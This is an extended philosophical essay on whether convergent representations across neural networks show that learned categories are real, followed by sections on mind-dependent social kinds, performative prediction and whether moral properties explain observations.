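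The tree result extends the agreement less than it seems to. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are as local as possible. That may be why the tree scores ranked the 204 pairs in almost the same order as the mutual nearest neighbour scores, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues also tested distances, by giving a shared link less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement cut the weight to about 0.39, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. When a disagreement of only 1% had about the same effect, both kept less than 6%. Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, but their rise with capability also flattened out. So the networks roughly agree on which things are more alike, but not on how much more. That may be enough for sharing a category, since two people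 can agree that a wolf is more like a dog than a cat is without agreeing on how much more, but it falls well short of a shared statistical model of reality.

### World models and models of matter

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement among world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. They built each model from an existing vision network, which they left unchanged, and a predictor they trained on one of five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or handling a rope. For the vision networks, they used three families of vision transformer (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and one network of an older design, ResNet.

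On most tasks, the predictors attached to SigLIP and MAE became more similar to a reference predictor attached to DINOv2 during training. The vision networks don't fully explain this similarity, because it usually dropped when the predictors began to transform their visual input and then often recovered with training. The ResNet predictor stayed unlike the rest. It also planned worst on four of the five tasks, so its different design may not be the only reason for the dissimilarity.

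Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained adapter in between. With first layers from the DINOv2 predictor and last layers from the SigLIP predictor, the combination reached the goal in 90% of attempts in the maze, compared with 100% for each original. In a harder task with a wall, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. When the first layers came from the MAE predictor, success in the wall task fell to 2% or less. Good predictors were thus partly interchangeable, but they differed only in the vision network that supplied their input. They shared a basic design and an objective, and for each task they learned from the same environment.

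*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 scientific models, some of which take a molecule as a string of letters and others as the positions of its atoms. The better a model predicted the energies of materials, the more closely it matched the best model. String models and position models matched each other better than any vision and language models had in earlier work. Models of protein sequences matched models of protein structures almost twice as well as string models matched position models. The study used one layer from each model and 50,000 structures from each of several datasets, so width and depth are less likely to have inflated these scores.

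In a separate study, Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh mapped seven independently developed models of atoms into one shared space, and the map preserved the trends of the periodic table. Kakar describes the study in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*.

But the 59 models also agreed when they were wrong. On large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the materials models predicted badly, and nearly all represented the same limited information. By the global measures, they were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials. Anyone who judged the models by agreement alone would therefore have trusted them more on the molecules, even though their predictions there were bad.

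### What five agreeing learners are worth

The no-miracles argument holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not roughly right. Similarly, it would be a strange coincidence if many separate learners arrived at the same concept and it tracked nothing real. This argument from agreement is stronger the more independent the learners are.

Suppose a learner has a 0.9 chance of forming a certain concept if it is real and a 0.3 chance if it is not. One learner that has the concept favours its reality by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 to 1. If five learners are independent and all have it, the odds in its favour are

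(0.9 / 0.3)⁵ = 3⁵ = 243 to 1.

If the five learners share every cause of error, either all of them form the concept or none do. The other four then add no evidence beyond the first, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Someone who was initially 10% confident that the concept was real would become 96% confident if the five learners were independent, but only 25% confident if they were completely dependent.

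Real learners fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the five share every cause of error and a 90% chance that they are independent. The odds are then

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9⁵) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 19 to 1.

A modest suspicion of a common cause cuts the original odds by more than nine-tenths. If 20 learners all have the concept, the odds fall further, to less than 7 to 1, because 20 independent learners would all find even a real concept only 12% of the time. Perfect agreement among so many therefore suggests that something made them alike.

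### Shared human data

The most obvious common cause of the agreement is that people produced the data. People walk dogs on leads, then write about it and take photographs, so a language model learns that "lead" often occurs near "dog" and a vision model learns that leads often appear next to dogs. On Ramidi and Scharp's account, patterns in how people experience the world cause patterns in the words, pixels and sounds they produce, and the networks encode those patterns.

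The choice of test can increase the measured agreement between models. Alexei Efros, who has advised three members of the original team, points out in Quanta Magazine that a Wikipedia picture and its caption contain much the same information by design, while most of what people see is harder to put into words. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that a representation depends on both the network and its input data, so the network's capacity alone is unlikely to explain the agreement.

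Shared data can make models agree about things that do not exist. As Ramidi and Scharp note, a model trained on English and one trained on Portuguese will both put "dragon" close to their words for serpent and monster, and a vision model will do the same with pictures of dragons. A real regularity in human storytelling causes this agreement.

Explaining agreement by shared data doesn't rule out realism, because the patterns in people's experience also have causes. Dark clouds come before rain whether or not anybody writes about it, so two networks that learn this from human records have learned something about the weather. But human records also describe dragons, and networks trained on those records can agree about dragons too, so their agreement doesn't show whether a concept tracks something real.

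A realist can point to cases where people had much less influence on the pattern. Biologists read a protein's amino acid sequence from genes, and usually find its shape by other methods, such as scattering X-rays from a crystal. Sequence and shape are related because of how proteins fold, which people didn't choose. If a network trained on sequences groups proteins the way one trained on shapes does, it is hard to attribute the agreement to the interests of writers and photographers. This evidence is somewhat weakened because some of the models in Edamadaka and colleagues' comparison had learned from both sequences and shapes. The match between models that read molecules as strings and models that use atomic positions is also less surprising than it sounds, because the string states which atoms bond with which, and for the small molecules in the test this nearly fixes where the atoms are.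 The realist can still reply that the two inputs share this information because they describe the same molecule.

Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues compared brain recordings from people and macaques viewing the same 92 pictures of objects. The two species' brains grouped the objects in partly similar ways. Human culture cannot be the whole explanation, because macaques have no language and take no photographs, but their eyes and brains are much like ours.

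### Shared design and shared instruments

Networks can also agree because engineers built them in similar ways. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of contrastive training, which pulls matching examples together and spreads everything else evenly over a sphere. Two networks that share only this procedure may end up with similarly shaped representations.

On familiar materials, the scientific models that shared training data but not a design matched better than those that shared a design but not training data. On unfamiliar molecules, the models clustered by design instead. A natural interpretation is that a network depends on its training data where it has some and on the inductive bias of its design where it has none.

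A bias that models share can be correct. A molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule is rotated, and some engineers build this rule into their networks. The engineers of Orb V3, a family of models, instead used a penalty during training to encourage the networks to follow the rule. Edamadaka and colleagues found that versions trained with the penalty closely matched networks with the rule built in, while versions trained without the penalty did not. The engineers caused this agreement by giving both kinds of network a true rule of physics. The agreement is good evidence that the networks incorporated the rule, but because the engineers supplied it, the agreement is not new evidence that the rule is true.

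Recording instruments raise a similar problem. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary cameras record only the light people can see (about 380 to 780 nanometres), usually from human eye level, and that audio equipment suits human hearing. All the data come from one planet, with its own gravity, atmosphere and living things. Networks trained on such recordings could therefore agree on a way of representing the world that reflects only how it appears to creatures like us.

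Most of the materials models learned from computer calculations rather than measurements, and most of these calculations used closely related versions of one approximation to quantum mechanics. If the approximation misjudges some kind of bond, the models will probably agree on the mistake. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but matched the other good models poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had settled on a solution that would not work well elsewhere, and it did worse than Orb V3 on a broader test. But it had also learned from different molecules and from calculations that used a different approximation, so its disagreement may partly reflect its training data.

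### Similar pressures

The May 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that learners form similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments. For example, every learner has limited memory and computing power, so all of them benefit from concepts that compress their data. The essay compares this to convergent evolution in biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy.

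Convergence of this kind can depend on an earlier accident. The shark's shape requires a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different. The essay draws a parallel with image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs but misclassify them after changes that people barely notice. One classifier, for example, labelled an altered picture of a panda a gibbon. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. People could understand the changes that fooled these networks. When a picture of an elephant was altered so that the network saw a dinosaur, for instance, the elephant gained green skin and spikes. So networks trained on the same kind of data shared more of the human concept only after researchers added this constraint.

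This is a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis, which attributes the agreement to the world itself. The essay argues that agreement among similar learners doesn't show whether a concept reflects the world or the pressures those learners share. One reader replied that this contrast is unclear. If the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to save time and memory, nearly all learners face them, and a concept that follows from those pressures alone is fully natural. On this view, the hypotheses differ only where agreement requires some further pressure, as it apparently did for elephants and dinosaurs.

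The biological comparison also supports realism more than the essay suggests. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because selection favoured shapes that reduce water's resistance to movement. Someone who had never seen the sea could learn from those bodies that water resists movement, and roughly which shapes reduce the resistance. Similar pressures on models are therefore an alternative to the realist explanation only when they are unrelated to what the concept is supposed to track. For example, a memory limit favours any short description, so the agreement it produces may reflect the limit more than the world.

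### What the shared structure is about

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a structure. They take no position on whether the agreement is growing or whether the shared structure is accurate. They reject the further claim that it represents the *fundamental* structure of reality. They attribute that claim to Huh and colleagues because of their comparison with Plato.

Besides the example of dragons, they give the reason that many ordinary words describe how things affect us. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in room-temperature water, the water will feel cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Some statements that sound factual also depend on a choice of units. If today is 5°C and tomorrow is 10°C, tomorrow is "twice as hot" in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 41°F and 50°F. Finally, they use Goodman's awkwardly defined "grue"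 to argue that our familiar categories might need equally awkward definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental.

These are good objections to the claim about fundamental reality, but a concept can track something real that is not fundamental. Temperature is real, for example, but does not appear in the basic laws of physics. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that "a shared statistical model of reality" can also mean something more modest. Networks might share a model of whatever produces their data, which leaves open what that source ultimately is.

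Landau and Keren raise a different worry, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, about what fixes the content of a representation. Suppose a pattern in a network becomes active when the network receives a picture of a dog or a picture of a horse in bad light. The pattern might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. Measures of agreement cannot distinguish these interpretations, because they record only which pictures produce similar activity. A second network with the same pattern will respond to the same badly lit horses, so the score will be high on either interpretation.

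They look for a solution in the work of Nicholas Shea, who ties the content of a state to its job in the whole system. If later layers use the pattern to produce the answer "dog", and training stabilised it because that answer was usually correct, that is a reason to count the horse as an error. Researchers would then have to find out how each network uses the pattern, which they cannot learn by comparing neighbours. The objection is less damaging to someone who claims only that the shared pattern matches a regularity in the world, whatever the pattern is about. But a realist who says that five networks represent the *same* kind still has to explain what makes it that kind and not a slightly different one that has given the same results so far.

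### Which learners would be independent enough?

Independence matters only for the causes of error that someone has reason to suspect. The table lists some pairs of learners and the common causes that could still explain any agreement between them.

| Learners | Common causes of agreement that remain |
|---|---|
| Two networks with the same design and data | Everything except the random starting weights |
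| Two networks with different designs and the same data | The data, and often the training objective |
| A vision network and a language network | Human interests and categories, and often the design |
| A network for protein sequences and one for protein shapes | Which proteins biologists chose to study, and often the design |
| A person and a macaque | Shared ancestry, and similar eyes and brains |

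The most useful comparison removes the suspected cause of the agreement and keeps the proposed real property. If human vision might explain the agreement, researchers could train one network on radar or sonar recordings and another on photographs of the same places. If the approximation behind the materials data might explain it, they could train a model on laboratory measurements alone. They should also check for agreement on cases that both networks predict well, since the materials models showed that networks can agree on cases they predict poorly.

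Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing networks trained on data from different cultures, and building simulated worlds in which researchers know the underlying variables. A simulated world can produce pictures, sounds and descriptions of the same events, so researchers can check whether separately trained networks recover those variables. They could also add a misleading cue, such as snow behind every husky, and count how many networks rely on it. This would replace the assumed 0.3 in the calculation above with a measured rate, and show how correlated the networks' mistakes are.

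## Can a category be real and predictive yet depend on minds?

Networks trained separately on economic records might all form a concept of recession and use it to predict unemployment, even though recessions would not exist without people. Money and marriage also support predictions. Someone who finds a banknote can expect a shop to exchange food for it, and someone who learns that two strangers are married can expect them to share an address. These predictions depend little on physics. As *Money on My Mind* (2025) points out, the powers of money come mostly from laws, policies and people's recurring behaviour, so a complete chemical analysis of a banknote would not reveal what it can buy.

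### Ways of depending on minds

A thing may depend on minds only causally, because people brought it about. Chemists first made polyethylene, for example, but it is as real as any metal and would still exist if everybody died tomorrow.

Money depends on minds more deeply, because people's attitudes and actions are part of what money is. Khalidi points out that if a community suddenly gave up money for barter, its money would cease to exist even though the coins and notes remained. Emotions also depend on minds constitutively, since an emotion is a mental state.

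Some categories exist only if people have beliefs about the category itself. This is true of money but not of recessions. The philosopher Amie Thomasson argued that an economy can be in recession even if nobody thinks it is or has any idea what a recession is. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, uses this point to sort social categories by two questions.

| Examples | Must people have beliefs about the category? | Must people believe that each instance belongs to it? |
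|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes |

Racism requires some people to feel superior to others, but they need not have the concept of racism. War does require some concept of war, because it follows rules that people could not have made without one. Still, a border skirmish might drag on until historians could correctly call it a war, even though nobody did at the time. Someone is a permanent resident only if an official has decided that they are.

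Khalidi thinks that recessions and money could be natural kinds but that permanent residents usually could not, because a rule rather than a cause connects their properties. If a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, sociologists would have no reason to study why they swim so well, since the law would explain it. But legal categories can also acquire causal connections. Virtually all the immigrants who arrived in Canada in the 1990s settled in its 27 metropolitan areas, though no law required them to. So a network may only have learned a rule if it predicts that permanent residents have no criminal record, but it has learned something about how people behave if it predicts where they live.

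Many categories combine features that help explain things with features that are fairly arbitrary. Boyd gives the example of being legally married in New York State. The law requires consent, a psychological notion that matters in explaining what people do, but it also has fairly arbitrary requirements, such as that clergy be properly ordained.

### Searle on collective acceptance

John Searle asked how there can be objective facts about things that exist only because people believe in them. He answered that a community collectively accepts rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the United States, notes from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money. People have to accept only the general rule, so a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floor is still a ten-dollar bill, even if nobody ever thinks about it. Searle concluded that the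 existence of money is subjective but that the judgement "this is a ten-dollar bill" is objective.

Khalidi doubts that there can be objective facts about something that exists only in people's minds. Sherlock Holmes exists only in people's minds, so it is not an objective fact that he lived in Baker Street. If there are objective facts about money, money must be less subjective than Searle thought.

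Physical and causal facts also limit what people can treat as money. People in a warm country, for example, could not make it out of ice. Francesco Guala argues that accepting a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for money to exist. On his view, the rule merely helps people coordinate, and money exists because of the cooperation that results.

Searle imagined a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets out of hand and causes more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz. He thought it would still not be a war, because part of being a war is being thought to be one. Khalidi replies that a judge could correctly conclude it was a brawl, even if every guest insisted it was a party. If he is right, a whole community can be mistaken about its own categories, so predictive success can be evidence about a social category in much the same way as about a chemical one.

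### People who change when they are classified

Ian Hacking had a different reason for treating categories of people as special. People react to being classified, and their reactions can change the category. He called this the looping effect. His first example in *Kinds of People* (2006) is multiple personality. Around 1970 there were a few sensational cases, and some psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists encouraged patients to reveal more of them, and the larger numbers became part of the diagnosis. Psychiatrists also came to believe that the cause was forgotten sexual abuse in childhood, and patients then recovered memories of it. In 1986 Hacking was confident that there would never be bars for people with multiple personalities, but he visited one in 1991.

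Hacking called people "moving targets" because classifying them can change them, unlike quarks. He doubted that categories of people could be natural kinds, because the divisions between them depend partly on the classifiers and because what researchers learn about the people may soon be out of date. By 2006 he had abandoned the contrast between human kinds and natural kinds. He still thought some classifications were more natural than others, but he no longer believed that natural kinds formed a definite class.

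Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, objects that a diagnosis can change patients without changing the category. Doctors have to revise the category only if many patients change in the same way. This happened with multiple personality, but often it doesn't. Infants with phenylketonuria, an inherited inability to process one component of protein, benefit from a diet low in that component, however the diagnosis affects the family's life.

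Looping also occurs with nonhuman animals. People bred the tamest wolves with one another until the animals were no longer wolves, and then classified them as dogs. If dogs are a natural kind, looping does not prevent a category from being one. Hacking answered that dogs, unlike people, are unaware of how people classify them. But Khalidi points out that children diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may also be unaware of their diagnosis, and may change only because parents and teachers treat them differently.

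In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann (2020) thinks both sides overemphasize change. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls, but this causes chemists no trouble because they understand it. She argues that human categories behave unexpectedly because they often combine a base kind with a social status, and researchers find it hard to tell which of the two produces a pattern. This can happen even when nothing seems to change. Suppose schools believe left-handed children cannot draw, and so give them fewer drawing lessons. The children's results will confirm the belief every year. Left-handedness will reliably predict poor drawing, but because of how the schools treat left-handed children, not because of anything about their hands.

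### Social roles as stabilisers

Boyd held that kinds are clusters of properties with a common mechanism, and he extended this account to defend social kinds against Hacking. He accepted that classifying people can affect them profoundly, but only through ordinary causes. The diagnosis of multiple personality, for example, changed patients through clinics, therapists and television programmes. Boyd called social practices "metaphysically innocent", meaning that adopting a new theory does not by itself change what it describes. A historian's categories, for instance, cannot alter people who are already dead. A social category that supports predictions therefore has to fit the causal structure of society, even though people's ideas helped produce that structure.

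Ron Mallon describes a mechanism that could hold such a cluster together. In *The Construction of Human Kinds*, he treats socially constructed kinds as real and sometimes stable products of how people think and talk. Tsou's *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories* explains that, on Mallon's account, a social role exists when a community associates a category of person with certain beliefs, and these beliefs are common knowledge. For example, everyone knows what police officers may do, and knows that others know it. Drivers slow down when they see an officer, and new officers learn to behave as the public and their colleagues expect. These shared expectations are why an officer's powers, habits and effects on other people go together.

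Tsou objects that such roles may support predictions only for a while, and that robust predictions about categories of people require a biological mechanism. This is plausible for psychiatric diagnoses, which have changed a lot as ideas about them changed. But it would be too strict as a general rule, because economists can make lasting generalisations about how unemployment affects wages without identifying anything biological that the unemployed share.

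### A forecast that makes itself correct

When feedback stabilises a category, the predictions that use it can be accurate partly because people act on them. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, since an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let *ŷ* be a public forecast between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*ŷ*) be the outcome when people know about it. The forecast comes true if

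*ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*).

At least one such forecast always exists if the outcome also lies between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the forecast. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 1 must be exactly right.

Suppose a bank charges more interest when it expects more borrowers to default, and the higher payments cause some of them to do so. Let the true default rate be

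*R*(*ŷ*) = 0.2 + 0.5*ŷ*.

| Bank's forecast | Actual default rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |

Only the forecast of 0.4 is correct. A bank that first forecasts 0.2 will see a rate of 0.3. If it then forecasts 0.3, it will see 0.35, and if it forecasts 0.35, it will see 0.375. Each revision halves the forecast's distance from 0.4.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning to machine learning in 2020. They called a model performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that result from using it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. In the bank's case, the response is weak enough because raising the forecast by one point raises the default rate by only half a point. If the default rate rose by two points instead,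 each revision would move the forecast further from the stable value.

Once the bank forecasts 0.4, an auditor could sample new borrowers every year and always find a default rate of about 0.4. Yet half of these defaults would not have happened if the bank had forecast no defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because new data never contradict the models.

The most accurate forecast may not even be the stable one. Score the bank by the average squared difference between its forecast and what each borrower does, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. With a forecast of 0.4, the error is

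0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

If the bank forecasts 0, one borrower in five defaults and the error is only 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. This forecast is wrong about the default rate but has a lower error, because cheaper loans make borrowers' behaviour more uniform and easier to predict. A forecast can therefore reduce error by changing the world instead of describing it more accurately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

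Sometimes any one of several conflicting forecasts can come true because people believe it. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but the same bank may survive if they expect it to. Forecasters in two identical towns could then make opposite predictions and both have perfect records.

A model can become more accurate because people use it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes how traders used the Black–Scholes–Merton model to price options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. According to the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, the model "made itself true" by shaping what traders did. MacKenzie distinguishes models like this one, whose use makes the world match them more closely, from models that only change behaviour. A prediction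 can also become false because people act on it. If a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers may switch to it and cause a traffic jam.

### What accuracy is then evidence for

The no-miracles argument is weaker in the bank's case, because the forecast's influence could explain its success as well as an independent fact about the borrowers could. AlphaFold 2 doesn't raise this problem, since predicting a protein's shape does not make the protein fold that way. A forecast can affect people only if someone sees or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes slightly too far in suggesting that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people.

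Testing the model on new borrowers will not show whether its forecast affects defaults if the bank makes the same forecast for them. Researchers have to vary the forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention. The bank could randomly assign similar groups of borrowers forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 and set their interest rates to match. If both groups defaulted at a rate of 0.4, the forecast would not have affected the rate. If the rates were 0.3 and 0.5, the forecast would have caused the difference.

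The default rate is real in either case, since borrowers who default because of a forecast have still defaulted. The experiment would also reveal another regularity in how strongly borrowers respond to the bank's expectations. The bank could be wrong about this response, and would need to know it to predict the effects of a different lending policy. So accuracy under a single forecast is evidence of a regularity in the world, but not evidence that the regularity would exist without the forecast.

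### Which realists accept mind-dependent kinds?

If recessions and money are real, "real" cannot mean "mind-independent". In *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, Mason (2020) argues that dependence on minds is no reason to deny that social kinds are real. People who call social kinds unreal accept that money exists and that statements about it can be true or false. They can't just mean that money isn't fundamental, since they consider water real and it isn't fundamental either. Mason adds that depending on a mental state does not make something unreal. For example, knowing that Sacramento is the capital of California depends partly on believing it, but people really do know it. She doesn't claim to have proved that social kinds are real.

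Boyd, Khalidi and Mallon are realists who accept mind-dependent kinds. Khalidi argues that requiring real kinds to be independent of minds would make beliefs and pains as unreal as unicorns. He points out that tigers depend on life, and nobody thinks them less real for that. Real kinds need shared causes and effects, and he thinks some of those causes can be mental.

Others make independence from minds part of what realism means. Michael Devitt describes realism about the external world as the view that the world's existence and nature do not depend on what our minds do. According to Mason, Searle and Thomasson agree that money exists but deny that it is real, because of how it depends on our thoughts. Part of this disagreement is about the word "real", since all of them can accept the same predictions about what money will buy.

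Chakravartty (2022), in *Natural Kind Realism*, narrows the independence requirement. He defines a kind as real if it exists independently of being thought to exist, and he denies that a kind fails this test simply because it involves minds. Recessions seem to pass, because they can happen without anyone thinking there are recessions. Money is a harder case, because it exists only where people have thoughts about money.

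## Do moral properties explain anything we observe?

Khalidi and other realists count recessions and beliefs as real because they have causes and effects. If wrongness and injustice have effects too, they should count as real for the same reason. The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that they have effects.

*Ethics and observation* (Harman, 1977) compares two snap judgements. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong. Both judgements depend on what the observer has learned. To explain the physicist's judgement, it is reasonable to assume that a proton passed through the chamber and caused the trail. But to explain the moral judgement, we need only mention the burning cat and the observer's moral upbringing.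 Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation. The physicist's judgement is therefore evidence about protons, while the moral judgement is evidence only about the observer.

Harman argued that the children's *belief* that burning the cat was wrong would explain why they did it just as well as its actually being wrong would. He also thought ethics had less support from observation than mathematics. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists use arithmetic to explain what they see, so their observations support arithmetic indirectly.

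Harman concluded that we should take seriously nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, but he did not think it followed automatically. Claims about the average American never explain anything we observe about a particular American, yet we can find evidence for them by studying individuals. Moral facts might likewise consist of other facts that do explain things.

### Hitler's depravity

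Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the 1980s that moral facts explain a great deal. Oliveira and Perrine, in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, describe Sturgeon's best-known example. Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain what he did, and what he did explains why we believe he was depraved. So his depravity helps to explain our belief.

To support this, Sturgeon proposed a counterfactual test, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare course handout. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, that fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. But if Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews, so his depravity is relevant. The same test applies to the cat. For the children's act to have been innocent, something else about it would have had to be different, such as the cat being already dead and the children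 cremating it. An observer who could see that would not have thought the act wrong.

The test assumes that there are moral facts and that we know roughly what they are. A nihilist would instead ask what we would believe if Hitler had thought and done exactly the same things but nothing was ever wrong, and would answer that we would still call him depraved. Sturgeon thought his assumption was fair because Harman makes a similar one about physics. Someone who doubted all of particle physics could also explain the physicist's thought as a result of training. If Sturgeon is right, Harman's comparison gives people who don't already doubt morality no new reason to doubt it.

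A more serious problem is that the test is too easy to pass. If a car's shadow had not reached the bridge on a sunny day, the car would not have reached it either, but the shadow did not move the car. Harman objected in 1986 that Sturgeon also had to explain *why* our beliefs depend on the moral facts. Sturgeon then also required the property to have causal powers. He thought depravity gets these powers from the psychological facts it consists in, much as pain gets its powers from brain states.

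### Do the non-moral facts do all the explaining?

If depravity gets all its causal powers from other facts, we could apparently leave it out of the explanation. Hitler's hatred, his false beliefs, his indifference to suffering and his control of the German state seem enough to explain his orders. Calling him depraved would judge him without adding a cause.

This reasoning would eliminate too much. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) gives the example of valence, an atom's capacity to combine with others. Physicists can explain valence by the atom's structure, but that is no reason to think that valence doesn't exist or that chemists explain nothing with it.

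Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a general defence of such explanations, called program explanation. Suppose a sealed flask of water cracks when the water boils. One molecule struck the glass and broke the first bond, but the temperature is still a good explanation, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to do so. Pettit, in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, says that a higher-level property "programs for" an effect if the facts that realise it in this case produce the effect, and any other facts that could have realised it would have done so too. Someone who knew only the path of the one molecule would not know that another would almost certainly have cracked the flask in its place, and could not predict what would happen to the next flask.

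The same reasoning applies to pain. Oliveira and Perrine note that we can predict that a runner in pain will stop, even if nobody has observed a runner in exactly that brain state. Defenders of moral explanation think that "depraved" supports predictions in the same way, because it groups people whose psychology differs in detail.

But depravity fits Pettit's definition badly. Depraved people may be sadists, swindlers or cowards who would betray anyone, and few of them would order a genocide. Depravity might program for something vaguer, such as harming others whenever it is profitable and safe, but the psychological description "indifferent to other people's suffering" may predict this just as well. Program explanation shows that lower-level facts need not displace higher-level ones, but not that a moral concept predicts better than a psychological one at the same level.

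Sturgeon's allies need that further claim. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, call them Cornell realists, because most of them studied or worked at Cornell University. Brogaard and Slote say these realists deny that purely descriptive language could replace moral language without losing explanatory power. The realists' case for this would be stronger if they could say which natural property a moral word stands for and what that property does.

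### Boyd's cluster of human goods

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, proposed such a property for "good". He began with a version of the no-miracles argument about scientific methods. Scientists rely on theories they already accept to build instruments, design experiments and judge evidence, so Boyd thought these methods could work only if the theories were approximately true.

People reason about morality by comparing general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revising whichever seems less secure, a procedure called reflective equilibrium. Critics object that anyone who starts from existing opinions can only make those opinions more consistent. Boyd answered that scientists also start from existing opinions, and that they still make discoveries if those opinions are close enough to the truth for observation to correct them.

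Boyd used his account of kinds as clusters of properties to say what moral observation is about. People need friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art, recreation and much else. He thought that these goods, in moderation, support one another, and that mutual respect, political democracy and access to education help hold them together. On his account, goodness is this cluster along with whatever maintains it, and an action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens what maintains them. Boyd meant the cluster to extend across a society, so that meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's.

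If that is what goodness is, people can study it as they study anything else about human beings, by observation, which for Boyd includes introspection and sympathy. Political change takes the place of experiments. He thought, for instance, that people could see the full moral peculiarity of slavery only after the first limited democracies. He even thought that ethics had a safer starting point than chemistry. Seventeenth-century chemists were lucky to guess that matter consists of particles, but it is no accident that people can recognise many of their own needs. (Others use the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs to argue against trusting them.)

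The comparison with science is weakest on prediction. Boyd has no equivalent of the discovery of Neptune, and he claimed only to show that moral realism is plausible. But he did say that moral realism, as he understood it, would be false if human goods could be balanced only in two or more incompatible ways, each of which sacrificed goods that the others protected. Some of his own examples suggest that this could be the case. He observed that people could explore their need for art only in cultures where some classes had leisure. Where other people's forced labour made that leisure possible, one group's goods depended on the sacrifice of another's.

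Boyd also expected that people who agreed about all the non-moral facts would agree about almost every everyday moral question. Researchers could test a weaker version of this claim by checking whether moral disputes shrink when factual disputes are resolved.

### Railton on injustice and unrest

Railton's theory makes more definite predictions. He holds that a real moral property would have to be independent of what we think about it and affect us in ways that can correct our thoughts and behaviour.

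Railton starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, so when he drinks the milk he feels worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear liquids instead, so these are in his interest, whatever he believes. Later he happens to buy some 7-Up and recovers, and after a few such trips he starts to want clear drinks when he is ill. His real interests have changed his desires, though he never worked out why.

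Railton then defines what is morally right as what would be rational from a social point of view that counts the interests of everyone affected equally and has full information. A society that heavily discounts some group's interests departs from this standard. He predicts that such a society will have a potential for unrest, and that unrest is more likely when the group gains resources, finds ways to organise or stops believing that change is impossible. The resulting pressure tends to make the society's norms give the group's interests more weight.

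Railton directly answers Harman, who thought that moral beliefs could explain everything moral facts are supposed to explain. Suppose a society neglects the interests of its farm workers, but everyone in it believes it is just. Railton expects low morale, alienation and weakening authority before anyone changes their mind about whether the society is just. The neglect would then help to explain why people later come to think it unjust.

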